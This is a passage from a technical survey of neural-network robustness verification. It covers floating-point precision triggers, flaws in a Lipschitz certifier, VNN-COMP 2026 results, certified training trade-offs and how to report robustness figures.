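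|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 1 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, CPU | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 1 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 1 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

An evaluator who tested the first network with PyTorch on a GPU in batches of ten would have found nothing wrong, but it fails on the same hardware when it processes images one at a time.

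Szász and colleagues then ran the verifiers on the first 100 test images. "Caught" means a verifier certified none of them, and "missed" means it certified at least one.

| Verifier | Arithmetic and hardware | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 64-bit CPU | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| MN-BaB | 64-bit GPU | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
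| β-CROWN | 32-bit CPU, 64-bit CPU and 64-bit GPU | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| GCP-CROWN | 64-bit CPU | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly | 64-bit CPU | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| RefinePoly | 64-bit CPU | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| DeepZ | 64-bit CPU | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| RefineZono | 64-bit CPU | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |

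Most of the misses are verdicts that hold in exact arithmetic, where the Order 2 and Order 3 networks behave normally, but are wrong for at least one possible way of computing the network. The exception is β-CROWN's 32-bit run on a precision trigger aimed at 64-bit machines. As Szász and colleagues define that trigger, its sum has the same value in 64-bit and exact arithmetic, so the verdict was wrong there too.

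The Order 3 network did not misbehave in any of the eight settings, so the result depends on a strict standard. Szász and colleagues think verifiers should reject the network anyway, because it is hard to list every order of addition that a complex system might use. That standard is reasonable if the weights come from someone with a motive to hide a trigger, but for a network trained in good faith, the result shows only a gap in the guarantee.

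### Bugs in a Lipschitz-based certifier

Besides rounding errors, a verifier may have bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in a certifier published by Leino and colleagues. This certifier calculates Lipschitz constants once for the whole network, then certifies an input if its L2 margin is large enough.

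The worst flaw was in the calculation of those constants. To find how much a layer could stretch a vector, the program repeatedly multiplied a vector by the layer's weights, dividing by the vector's length each time to keep the numbers manageable. It added 0.000000001 to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When the weights were small, this addition was no longer negligible and made the estimated stretch too low.

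Tobler and colleagues exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubling those in the last layer. The changes cancel out, so the network behaves as before. The certifier still reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. An attack found adversarial examples for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so the true robust accuracy was below 14%.

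The second flaw was that the program certified the output at every radius if all the scores were equal, although a tie lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent, without altering the network. The third flaw was a rounding error that gave networks with extremely small weights a Lipschitz constant of zero, and so an unlimited safe radius.

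Even without these bugs, the repeated-multiplication method approaches the true stretch from below, so it never gives the guaranteed upper limit that a certificate requires.

### Errors in the 2026 competition

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, is a broader check because it runs many tools on the same problems. As in the previous year, the 2026 competition gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues then rescaled each benchmark's totals so that the best tool received 100.

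The organisers also tightened the check on counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on the limits of the region, which enlarged it. The two-input network is robust at a radius of 0.7499, for example, but a tolerance of 0.0001 would admit (0.75, 0) as a counterexample. One tool could then prove robustness and another refute it, and both would be marked correct. In 2026 the input had to lie inside the original region with no tolerance, and the organisers ran the network on it using a single fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime.

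A tolerance of 0.0001 still applies to the network's output. A tool earns full points for a counterexample that relies on this tolerance, but the counterexample cannot be used to penalise another tool that reported "robust". For example, the network is robust at a radius of 0.74996, but the input (0.74996, 0) has a margin of 0.00008, so a tool could submit it and score 10 points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because machines round differently and a result from one cannot settle such close cases for all the others.

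The table gives results for the competition's regular track, which had 3,373 instances. It covers every tool with recorded errors, plus the runner-up, Vibecheck.

| Tool | Place | Accepted answers | Incorrect or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | None listed |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 6 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 14 |
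| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 |

About 3.4% of NeuralSAT's definite answers and 4.0% of nnenum's were incorrect or unsupported, compared with 0.03% for α,β-CROWN. The last column also counts cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample, so these percentages are not rates of false proofs. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

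A low or empty error count is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, because it includes only the mistakes someone caught. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for extremes and can report "robust" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition accepted 204 of them and recorded only two errors for the tool. The same caution applies to Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

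### Why agreement between tools is weak evidence

A valid counterexample from one tool proves that another tool's "robust" result is wrong. When every tool reports "robust", the competition has no counterexample to check, and the tools may share a mistake. SuperSimple uses the bound-propagation library developed for α,β-CROWN, and Bright implements several of the same published methods. Tools with entirely separate code may still share the assumption that networks compute with real numbers. In Szász and colleagues' experiment, every verifier missed the precision trigger.

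The choice of test instances can also hide errors. The vision-transformer benchmark leaves out images that PGD could break, and its proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. A program that printed "robust" without reading the network could earn up to 2,000 points on the benchmark's 200 instances, unless another tool found a counterexample that PGD had missed. The CIFAR-100 benchmark is a better test because about 18% of its instances have known adversarial examples. If other tools found them all, the same program would average 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 150, or about −19 points per instance.

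### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to test verifiers on instances with known answers. One 2026 benchmark, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 logic problems translated into networks, much as in Katz and colleagues' hardness proof. Half of the problems have a solution, and the right verdict is known for each. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples placed where PGD is unlikely to find them. The two-input network can serve the same purpose, since any verifier that reports it as robust at 0.76 is unsound. A wrong answer on such a test disqualifies a tool, but a perfect score rules out only the bugs that these small, artificial problems would trigger.

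A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always lies between them. This conservative rounding is slower than ordinary arithmetic and loosens the bounds, and it doesn't account for a machine that runs the network with a different order of addition. In single precision, 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 equals 2 when added from left to right. Every step is exact, so a conservative verifier that uses this order reports 2 as both bounds. A machine that starts with 2^24 and adds the 1s one at a time rounds each of them away. After subtracting 2^24 it gets 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds.

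Szász and colleagues show that such bounds are valid if the deployed system always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. The certificate applies only to that system, and a new graphics card or software library may invalidate it. Jia and Rinard therefore want verifiers to specify which implementations their results cover.

They also discuss using exact fractions, which would remove rounding from the verifier. The deployed network would have to use exact arithmetic too, though, and they knew of no standard library that offered it. Another option is to restrict weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, far enough apart that every machine can round to the same result. This can make verification both sound and complete, but it changes the network.

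Another approach is to have the verifier write out its proof for a separate program to check. For the two-input network at a radius of 0.6, the proof is the list of three cases from branch and bound, with a linear bound for each. The checker confirms that the cases cover the region and that each bound is valid, without repeating the search. The checker can be much smaller than the verifier, which makes it easier to trust. But the verifier must record every case, and a hard instance may need hundreds of thousands. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs of robustness as a longer-term goal for the competition, so most users won't have them for now.

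Tobler and colleagues instead verified the certifier. They rewrote it in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code, and used a method that approaches the Lipschitz constants from above. The proofs rule out the first two flaws. The third cannot arise because the program computes with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Certifying each input then took about 8 milliseconds.

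The verified program gave certified accuracies at most 0.22 percentage points lower than the unverified program did for the same networks. A larger limitation is that it accepts only simple fully connected ReLU networks without added constants. Its CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 35.95% at an L2 radius of 0.141, compared with 81.7% for the unverified LipNeXt.

The Dafny proof still assumes a network that computes with real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether that matters by running the same networks in single precision. Specially constructed inputs produced false certificates, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificates. Murray then added a constant of one million to the last hidden layer of the MNIST network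 and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 images, but the attack refuted 24 of those certificates. Similar changes to the CIFAR-10 network led to 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

These results suggest that rounding is a minor risk for ordinary networks but a serious one when the supplier of the weights may be hostile. The attack could have missed some failures, so the counts are minimums, and finding no failures on the unaltered networks does not prove that none exist.

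Murray's remedy is to certify an input only if

margin > K × ε + D,

where K is the Lipschitz constant for the margin and D limits the effect of rounding on the margin anywhere in the region. D has to be a separate term because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no larger K could cover it. The method rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted. It cost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where measurements made before deployment recovered most of the loss.

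The guarantee assumes standard rounding rules, which some systems break by replacing extremely small numbers with zero. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The other tool's code is verified, but only for a network computed in exact arithmetic, so neither tool gives an evaluator verified code for a network that runs in floating point.

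### Accepting a verdict

1. Confirm that the verifier analysed the deployed weights and any preprocessing, with the intended norm and radius.
2. If the verdict is a counterexample, check without any tolerance that it lies in the region, then run it on the deployed system. If the error appears only on some machines, name them.
3. If the verdict is "robust", run the same version of the verifier on instances with known answers, including some that are not robust. Reject the tool if it calls any of those robust.
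4. Attack the network in its deployed form, with the same hardware, precision and batch sizes. Compare the lowest margin found with the verifier's lower bound. A margin clearly below that bound exposes a fault even if it is still positive.
5. Compare the network's outputs in single and double precision. If they differ by nearly as much as the proven margin, treat the verdict as unknown.
6. If the weights come from an untrusted source or a false verdict would be costly, require a certificate that covers floating-point execution on the deployed system. Without one, state that the proof applies to the network in real arithmetic.

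## Judging what a certificate covers: network size, accuracy and attacks left out

A certificate that passes these checks holds only for the inputs on the evaluator's list, the region around each of them, and the network that the verifier analysed. A proof for the two-input network at (0, 0) with an L∞ radius of 0.7 does not cover the input (0, 1), where the maximum safe radius is only 0.25. It also does not cover software that runs before the network. If the system doubles every sensor reading first, a change of 0.4 at the sensor becomes 0.8 at the network and can cause an error. The evaluator can include the doubling in the proof by treating it as an extra layer, but the same certificate then covers sensor changes of only up to 0.35.

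### New inputs and live inputs

Certified accuracy on a test set is a good estimate for other images only if the test set represents them. In figures from De Palma, one network trained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels had a certified accuracy of 13.96% on the full validation set at an L∞ radius of 1/255, but 5.6% on the first 500 images of that set. A random sample of 500 would rarely be off by more than about three percentage points, so the first 500 images are evidently harder than the rest.

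Tuning can also bias the estimate. De Palma chose training settings by their results on the evaluation images, as earlier papers on the subject had done. The proof for each image remains valid, but a certified accuracy obtained this way may somewhat overstate the certified accuracy on new images, even ones from the same source.

A deployed system also receives inputs whose correct class nobody knows. Suppose an attacker has already moved (0, 0) to (1, 0) in the example network. The network now picks the wrong class with a lead of 0.5, and a verifier can prove that no further change below 0.25 will alter this choice. A certificate computed at run time therefore cannot show whether someone has tampered with the input.

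### Being in a benchmark and being solved

The results of the 2026 verification competition are a good indication of which networks verifiers can handle. The table shows how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe. "Refuted" means that the verifier found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Region | Instances | Proved | Refuted |
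|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | L∞ | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of flight states | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | Boxes around sentence embeddings | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
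| Cersyve, controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | The whole bounded state space | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per property. But some of those properties let the attacker change only one pixel, which leaves far fewer units undecided than a change to the whole image. The benchmark's description also does not give the perturbation radii. The result shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, but 18 selected properties cannot give a certified accuracy for ImageNet.

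A verification tool can solve an instance by finding a counterexample, so "solved" does not mean "robust". The networks in the traffic-sign benchmark restrict most or all of their weights to +1 and −1, and the best one classifies 96.45% of unaltered German signs correctly. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the benchmark's instances, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any instance robust.

Verifiers have made clear progress on ACAS Xu, the aircraft networks from the Reluplex work. Verification originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

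The competition's vision-transformer benchmark uses two small networks because transformers are harder to verify. The networks have two and three layers, with three attention heads each and about 70,000 parameters. They use batch normalisation instead of the standard layer normalisation. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 59.78% for one and 62.21% for the other, and the attacker may change each input value by no more than 1/255.

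The competition's results for these transformers are uncertain. Subtracting each tool's proofs on the other benchmarks from its total leaves α,β-CROWN with 189 proofs across the 200 transformer instances and 72 object-detection instances, so it proved between 117 and 189 of the transformer instances. The same subtraction implies that another tool, ACT, declared all 200 robust. ACT may handle transformers better, and nobody produced a counterexample. But the proposers had removed images that PGD could break, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof. The organisers also recorded ten errors for ACT on other benchmarks, and on a set of simpler image classifiers it proved only two instances where the leaders proved 25. ACT's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that all 200 transformer instances are robust.

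### Spreading a proof over two processors

A verifier normally has to fit the network and its own working data into the memory of one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided this load between two processors by adapting two techniques used to train large models.

Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the matrices that hold the linear bounds across processors. In a test on a network with 4,096 inputs, a single hidden layer of 262,144 units and about a billion weights, peak memory fell from 26.8 gigabytes on one processor to 13.5 on each of two. The test measured the memory needed for a single pass of CROWN and did not establish that the network was robust. For deeper networks, the technique uses interval arithmetic in places, which made the bounds much looser for the six-layer digit classifier.

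Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the stored weights across processors and reassembles each layer's weights just before use, so the bounds are identical to those from one processor. It cut peak memory by 34% to 39% for fully connected networks with layers 4,096 or 8,192 units wide.

The memory saved on each processor by using two instead of one disappears during branch and bound. A six-layer MNIST network has 1.5 megabytes of weights, but the adjustable slopes in its bounds take up about 1.5 gigabytes. Peak memory was 1,537 megabytes on one processor and 1,541 megabytes on each of two. One of the competition's small transformers, with 0.3 megabytes of weights, needed about a gigabyte per processor.

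Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used two processors to prove a property of a CIFAR-100 network with about 95 megabytes of weights. A single processor proved the same property with slightly less memory than each of the two had needed. Their experiments show that a verifier can divide a large network's weights between processors without changing the bounds it computes, but they do not yet include a proof that one processor could not have completed. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name dividing the slopes as the next step.

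### The accuracy cost of training for proofs

Training a network to be easy to certify lowers its accuracy. Computing the exact worst loss within the allowed region is as hard as verification, so training has to approximate it. Adversarial training uses the loss at a point found by an attack, which may be too low, while certified training uses a bound from a verifier, which may be too high.

The example network shows how the second choice can reduce clean accuracy. Multiplying both hidden outputs by k makes the margin 1.5 − k × (h1 + h2). We also assume that the input (1, 0) belongs to the other class.

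| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| True smallest margin around (0, 0) at ε = 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Lower bound from interval arithmetic | −0.9 | 0.06 |
| Lead of the other class at (1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.3 |

With k = 1, the network classifies both inputs correctly and is robust at (0, 0), but interval arithmetic cannot prove that it is robust there. Reducing k to 0.6 makes the proof succeed but causes the network to misclassify (1, 0). Clean accuracy on the two inputs falls from 100% to 50%, while robust accuracy at this radius stays at 50%. The accuracy was lost only because the interval bound is loose, since branch and bound could have certified the original network at (0, 0).

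Newer methods therefore mix the two kinds of training and use branch and bound afterwards. One of them, CC-IBP, calculates its loss from

(1 − w) × margin at the attacked input + w × lower bound from interval arithmetic.

The weight w controls how much training emphasises the provable bound. For CIFAR-10, De Palma used 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 but needed 0.5 at 8/255. De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, adds a term that pulls the network's internal features towards those of an adversarially trained "teacher". At 8/255, this raised average clean accuracy from 54.13% to 55.18% and left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

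The next table compares CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ radius of 8/255. The competition networks come from a 2026 benchmark built from recent certified training. SortNet is an older design whose structure limits its Lipschitz constant to 1.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma's teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% (first 500 images) |
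| CC-Dist | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |
| Competition network, standard width | 57.19% | Not listed | 35.49% |
| Competition network, wide | 57.74% | Not listed | 34.60% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | Not listed | 40.39% |

Comparing the teacher with the CC-Dist network gives the fairest measure of how training for proofs affects accuracy, because the two have the same architecture. This training lowered clean accuracy by 23 points and attacked accuracy by nearly five. The evaluator can prove that the CC-Dist network is robust on about 35% of images, but it could not prove this for the teacher on any of the first 500. The teacher may still be more robust, but its robust accuracy could be anywhere from near zero to 41.62%.

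The range is much narrower for the standard competition network. α,β-CROWN timed out on only 1.34% of the 10,000 test images, so the network's robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. A better verifier could raise the certified figure by at most 1.34 percentage points, and any larger gain would require a different network.

SortNet shows that one exists. Its certified accuracy is almost five points higher than that of the standard competition network, and its clean accuracy is about two points lower. De Palma notes that extra generated training images can improve it further. Its advantage does not hold on every task. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SortNet certifies 18.18% at a radius of 1/255, while CC-Dist certifies 27.88%. Even SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 is far below the 67.8% that the strongest RobustBench networks in Scionis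 and colleagues' sample kept under attacks of equal radius.

### Norm balls and physical changes

Critics object that even a high certified accuracy may cover the wrong attacks. The attackers in Gilmer and colleagues' examples, who draw a line across a digit or knock down a road sign, do not stay within a norm ball. Cullen and colleagues make a broader version of this objection in the title of a 2025 paper, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. Both objections challenge the inference from a proved property to a secure system, not the proof itself.

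Supporters of verification can answer that the method doesn't require a norm ball. A verifier can work with any precisely described region, including the set of images that a physical change produces. The example network shows the possible benefit when the input (0, 1), which has a margin of 0.5, is rotated about the origin by up to some angle in either direction.

| Region that the verifier checks | Rotations it can prove safe |
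|---|---|
| The largest safe L∞ ball around (0, 1) | Below 14.5° |
| The smallest box that contains every rotated point | Below 30° |
| The rotated points alone | Below 48.6° |

The norm ball contains many changes that no rotation could cause, so it gives the weakest result. The box is better but also contains such changes. At 40°, for example, it includes the point (0.64, 1), which the network misclassifies even though no rotation of (0, 1) reaches it. A proof for a box covers every real rotation inside it, but a counterexample may be physically impossible.

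The MetaRoom benchmark uses such boxes for camera movement. Its designers project a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room into images, find the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the camera moves, and require the verifier to check every image within these limits. Six of the 100 instances have counterexamples, which may not correspond to any camera position.

The movements are also extremely small, for example 0.00001 m in either direction or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The translation interval is 0.02 mm long, so covering one centimetre would take 500 of them. The near-perfect score on MetaRoom shows that verifiers can handle this type of property, but a robot's camera will shake by much more than these movements.

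Another approach puts a generative network in front of the network under test. The generator turns a few numbers into an image, and the verifier checks every combination of those numbers within a range. One benchmark uses this method to slant handwritten digits, and α,β-CROWN solved all 72 instances. In another, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera image. The verifier's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 instances.

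This makes the region more realistic and reduces thousands of pixels to a few inputs. It also makes the result depend on the generator. If the generator never produces a wet runway or glare on the lens, the proof does not cover them. The critics' objection still applies, but it now concerns how well the generator models the world instead of the choice of norm.

### Controllers and the whole state space

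A controller with few inputs allows a much stronger kind of certificate. The evaluator can set limits on each quantity that describes the system, such as position and speed, and verify a property for every state within them. Because the proof doesn't depend on a list of test inputs, it also covers new inputs within those limits.

The Cersyve benchmark does this for control tasks with two to six state variables. For each task, a neural network serves as a safety certificate by marking some states as safe. The verifier must establish two facts:

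1. Every state that the network marks as safe satisfies the system's safety constraints.
2. From every such state, the controller's next action leads to another state that the network marks as safe.

Together they ensure that a system starting in a marked state never violates its constraints. The designers build the controller and the equations of motion into the network that the verifier checks, so the proof covers the feedback loop between them. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 instances and refuted the other six.

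A related benchmark concerns the stability of a drone with four rotors (a quadrotor) moving in two dimensions. It uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step, the drone settles at the target. Each instance covers a ring of states in which V lies between two randomly chosen values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the 80 instances and refuted the other 12, while no other tool proved any.

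The designers kept the problem manageable by replacing the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the proof applies to the approximation. It holds for the real drone only if V falls by more than K × e at each step, where e is the largest error in the predicted next state and K is a Lipschitz constant for V. An evaluator needs a separate bound on e that accounts for wind, worn motors and sensor errors. Without that bound, even a proof for the whole state space provides little evidence about the drone itself.

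### Language models

None of the competition's 24 regular benchmarks involves a network that generates text, so its results don't cover chatbots. The closest benchmark, safeNLP, has two small classifiers that could screen messages before they reach a larger system. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries.

The designers built each instance in four steps.

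1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognise.
2. Produce variants with the same meaning by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it.
3. Use Sentence-BERT, a network that represents sentences as lists of numbers, to convert every variant into a point in a space of 30 dimensions.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all the points, and ask whether the classifier recognises everything in it.

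The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 units. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs are deterministic and cover infinitely many points, but the embedding of a new rephrasing may fall outside the box. A counterexample may also be a point that no sentence produces. The verifier takes Sentence-BERT's output as given, so the proofs don't cover Sentence-BERT itself or anything a chatbot later writes.

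Deterministic proofs for text generators are still a research goal. Ladner and colleagues list *ZonoGPT* (2026) among the papers for NeuralSAT, and its subtitle describes it as a step "towards" a method for verifying large GPT models. One obstacle is size, since no transformer in the competition's regular track has more than 68 million parameters and large language models have billions. Another is defining the region of inputs that a proof should cover. If an attacker may add 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible additions, and no small box of numbers contains them all.

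A statistical bound avoids both problems by treating the model as a black box. The evaluator chooses a distribution of prompts, draws a sample, and counts how often the model gives an unacceptable answer. If 1,000 independent prompts produce no failures, the evaluator can state with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate for that distribution is below 0.69%. The calculation works for a model of any size if the test for an unacceptable answer is reliable.

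The result limits only the average failure rate, and an attacker needs just one prompt that works. The sample above is consistent with a failure rate of 0.5%, and at that rate someone who drew 1,000 new prompts from the same distribution would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one failure. An attacker can also write prompts that the distribution almost never produces, and the bound does not limit how often those succeed. Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but its theorem covers every change within the radius, whereas sampling prompts guarantees nothing about the prompts left out.

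## Reporting the result without overstating it

On its own, a figure such as "66% robust" leaves out the inputs, the radius, the version of the network, and whether the figure comes from a failed attack or a proof. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give a checklist for people who test defences. Each item would have exposed a flaw in several evaluations that later attacks overturned. They warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences of the time, did not pass them all.

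Their checklist mostly covers attacks. Later work on attack benchmarks and on verification has added other things to report, including query budgets, undecided inputs, rounding and the rules for accepting a counterexample.

### A template

| Item | What to state | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes, norm, radius and number of tries | Protection against one attacker is protection against all |
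| Network | The exact weights, any preprocessing and any rule for abstaining | The result also covers a retrained or modified version |
| Arithmetic | Precision, hardware, software versions and batch size | A proof about real numbers covers a machine that rounds |
| Inputs | Source, number, method of selection and exclusions | A selected sample represents the whole test set |
| Denominator | Whether inputs misclassified from the start count as failures | A share of the correctly classified inputs is a share of all inputs |
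| Clean accuracy | The figure for the same inputs | The defence has no cost |
| Attacked accuracy | The share of inputs on which every attack failed | An upper bound is the robust accuracy |
| Certified accuracy | The share proved robust, and whether the proof is deterministic or statistical | A guarantee with a small chance of error is certain |
| Undecided share | Timeouts, crashes and "unknown" answers, separate from counterexamples | An input without a proof is not robust |
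| Attacks | Implementation, version, settings and changes made for this defence | A weak attack's failure is the network's strength |
| Verifier | Tool, version, method, settings and tolerance for counterexamples | All verdicts from one tool carry the same guarantee |
| Compute budget | Attack queries and verification time per input | More searching would have changed nothing |
| Failed checks | Every suspicious test result and what the evaluator did about it | All the checks passed |

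The choice of denominator can change a result by more than ten percentage points. Bosman, Berger and colleagues note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that some papers leave out inputs that the network misclassifies before any perturbation. One CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 verification competition has a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. As a share of the correctly classified images, its certified accuracy is 79.05%. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who compares 79.05% with another network's share of all images will overestimate how robust the first network is relative to the second.

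An evaluation of a defence that can reject inputs needs to report more than the error rate, since a classifier that rejected every input would never make an error. Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve showing how clean accuracy falls as the defence rejects more inputs.

They also ask evaluators to combine attacks image by image, counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it. Suppose that one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks images 4 to 7. Reporting either attack alone would give an accuracy of 60%, but only three images survive both, so the accuracy under attack is 30%.

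When a network is published, readers can use it to settle many questions that a written description leaves open. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the trained weights and the code, with a single command that classifies one input. They report that Athalye's team, which broke most of the ICLR 2018 defences, spent five times as long rebuilding those defences as evaluating them.

A few attacks adapted to the defence are more informative than a long table of near-duplicates. Readers also need to know which implementation was used, because Cinà and colleagues' benchmark showed that an attack's strength can depend heavily on who programmed it. The number of steps matters too, and Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling it to check that the attack does not succeed more often. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so a small step count is a limitation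 of the test rather than part of the threat model.

Naming the verifier may not be enough to establish what its verdicts guarantee. Ladner and colleagues describe NNV, a competition tool that offers both exact analysis and a method with only probabilistic guarantees. The developers of PyRAT, another competition tool, claim that it accounts for rounding when run on a CPU, but it can also run on a GPU. A report should therefore state the method and hardware used for each group of verdicts. Ladner and colleagues list the exact code version for most tools and published their evaluation platform so that others can repeat the runs.

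Failed checks belong in the report even if the evaluator can explain them. These include signs of a stuck attack, a disagreement between two verifiers and a mathematically impossible accuracy. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Accuracy under attack above that level shows that the attack failed.

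### Two networks with overlapping ranges

The competition's benchmark of certified training includes three pairs of networks, each made up of a standard version and a wider one. Before the competition, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of the table is an upper bound, calculated by adding the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

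| Data and L∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
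| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The upper bounds assume that every image with neither a proof nor a timeout was misclassified or had a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues do not list counterexamples separately, but the assumption is plausible. The proposer sorted the images by running time into those that finished and those that timed out, and a complete verifier that finishes normally returns either a proof or a counterexample. If some runs crashed, the upper bounds could be higher, though never above clean accuracy.

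At 2/255 the standard network's certified accuracy is 5.76 points higher than the wide network's, but the ranges overlap, so this does not show that the standard network is more robust. Which network is more robust depends on the images that timed out. If none of the standard network's undecided images are robust, the wide network is ahead when more than about 40% of its own are. If all of the standard network's are robust, that threshold rises to about 86%. If the same share of undecided images is robust for both networks, the wide network is ahead when that share is above about 74%.

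Those images are the hardest cases for the verifier, so the results on the other images are a poor guide to them. Counterexamples don't show which network is more robust either. Under the same assumption, the verifier found them for 10.92% of the images on the standard network and 10.76% on the wide one. Without new proofs, an evaluator could show that the standard network is more robust only by finding adversarial examples for at least 858 of the wide network's 1,433 undecided images.

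The other two pairs also overlap, though by less than half a point at 8/255. In all three pairs, we can conclude that the verifier proved more images robust for one network than for the other, but not which network is more robust.

Certified accuracy can differ even between networks that compute the same function. Another competition benchmark uses a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network to make verification harder without changing its outputs. We can do the same to the two-input network by adding max(0, x2) to its margin and subtracting it again, using two separate hidden units. The margin is unchanged at every input, so the maximum safe radius around (0, 0) is still 0.75. But a linear relaxation bounds the two units separately, so its lower bound falls from 1.5 − 3ε to 1.5 − 3.5ε, and it proves robustness only for radii below about 0.43 instead of 0.5.

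### Sampling error

The ranges in the table apply to the tested images. An estimate for new images from the same source also has sampling error. If an evaluator picks n images at random and a share p of them is certified, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

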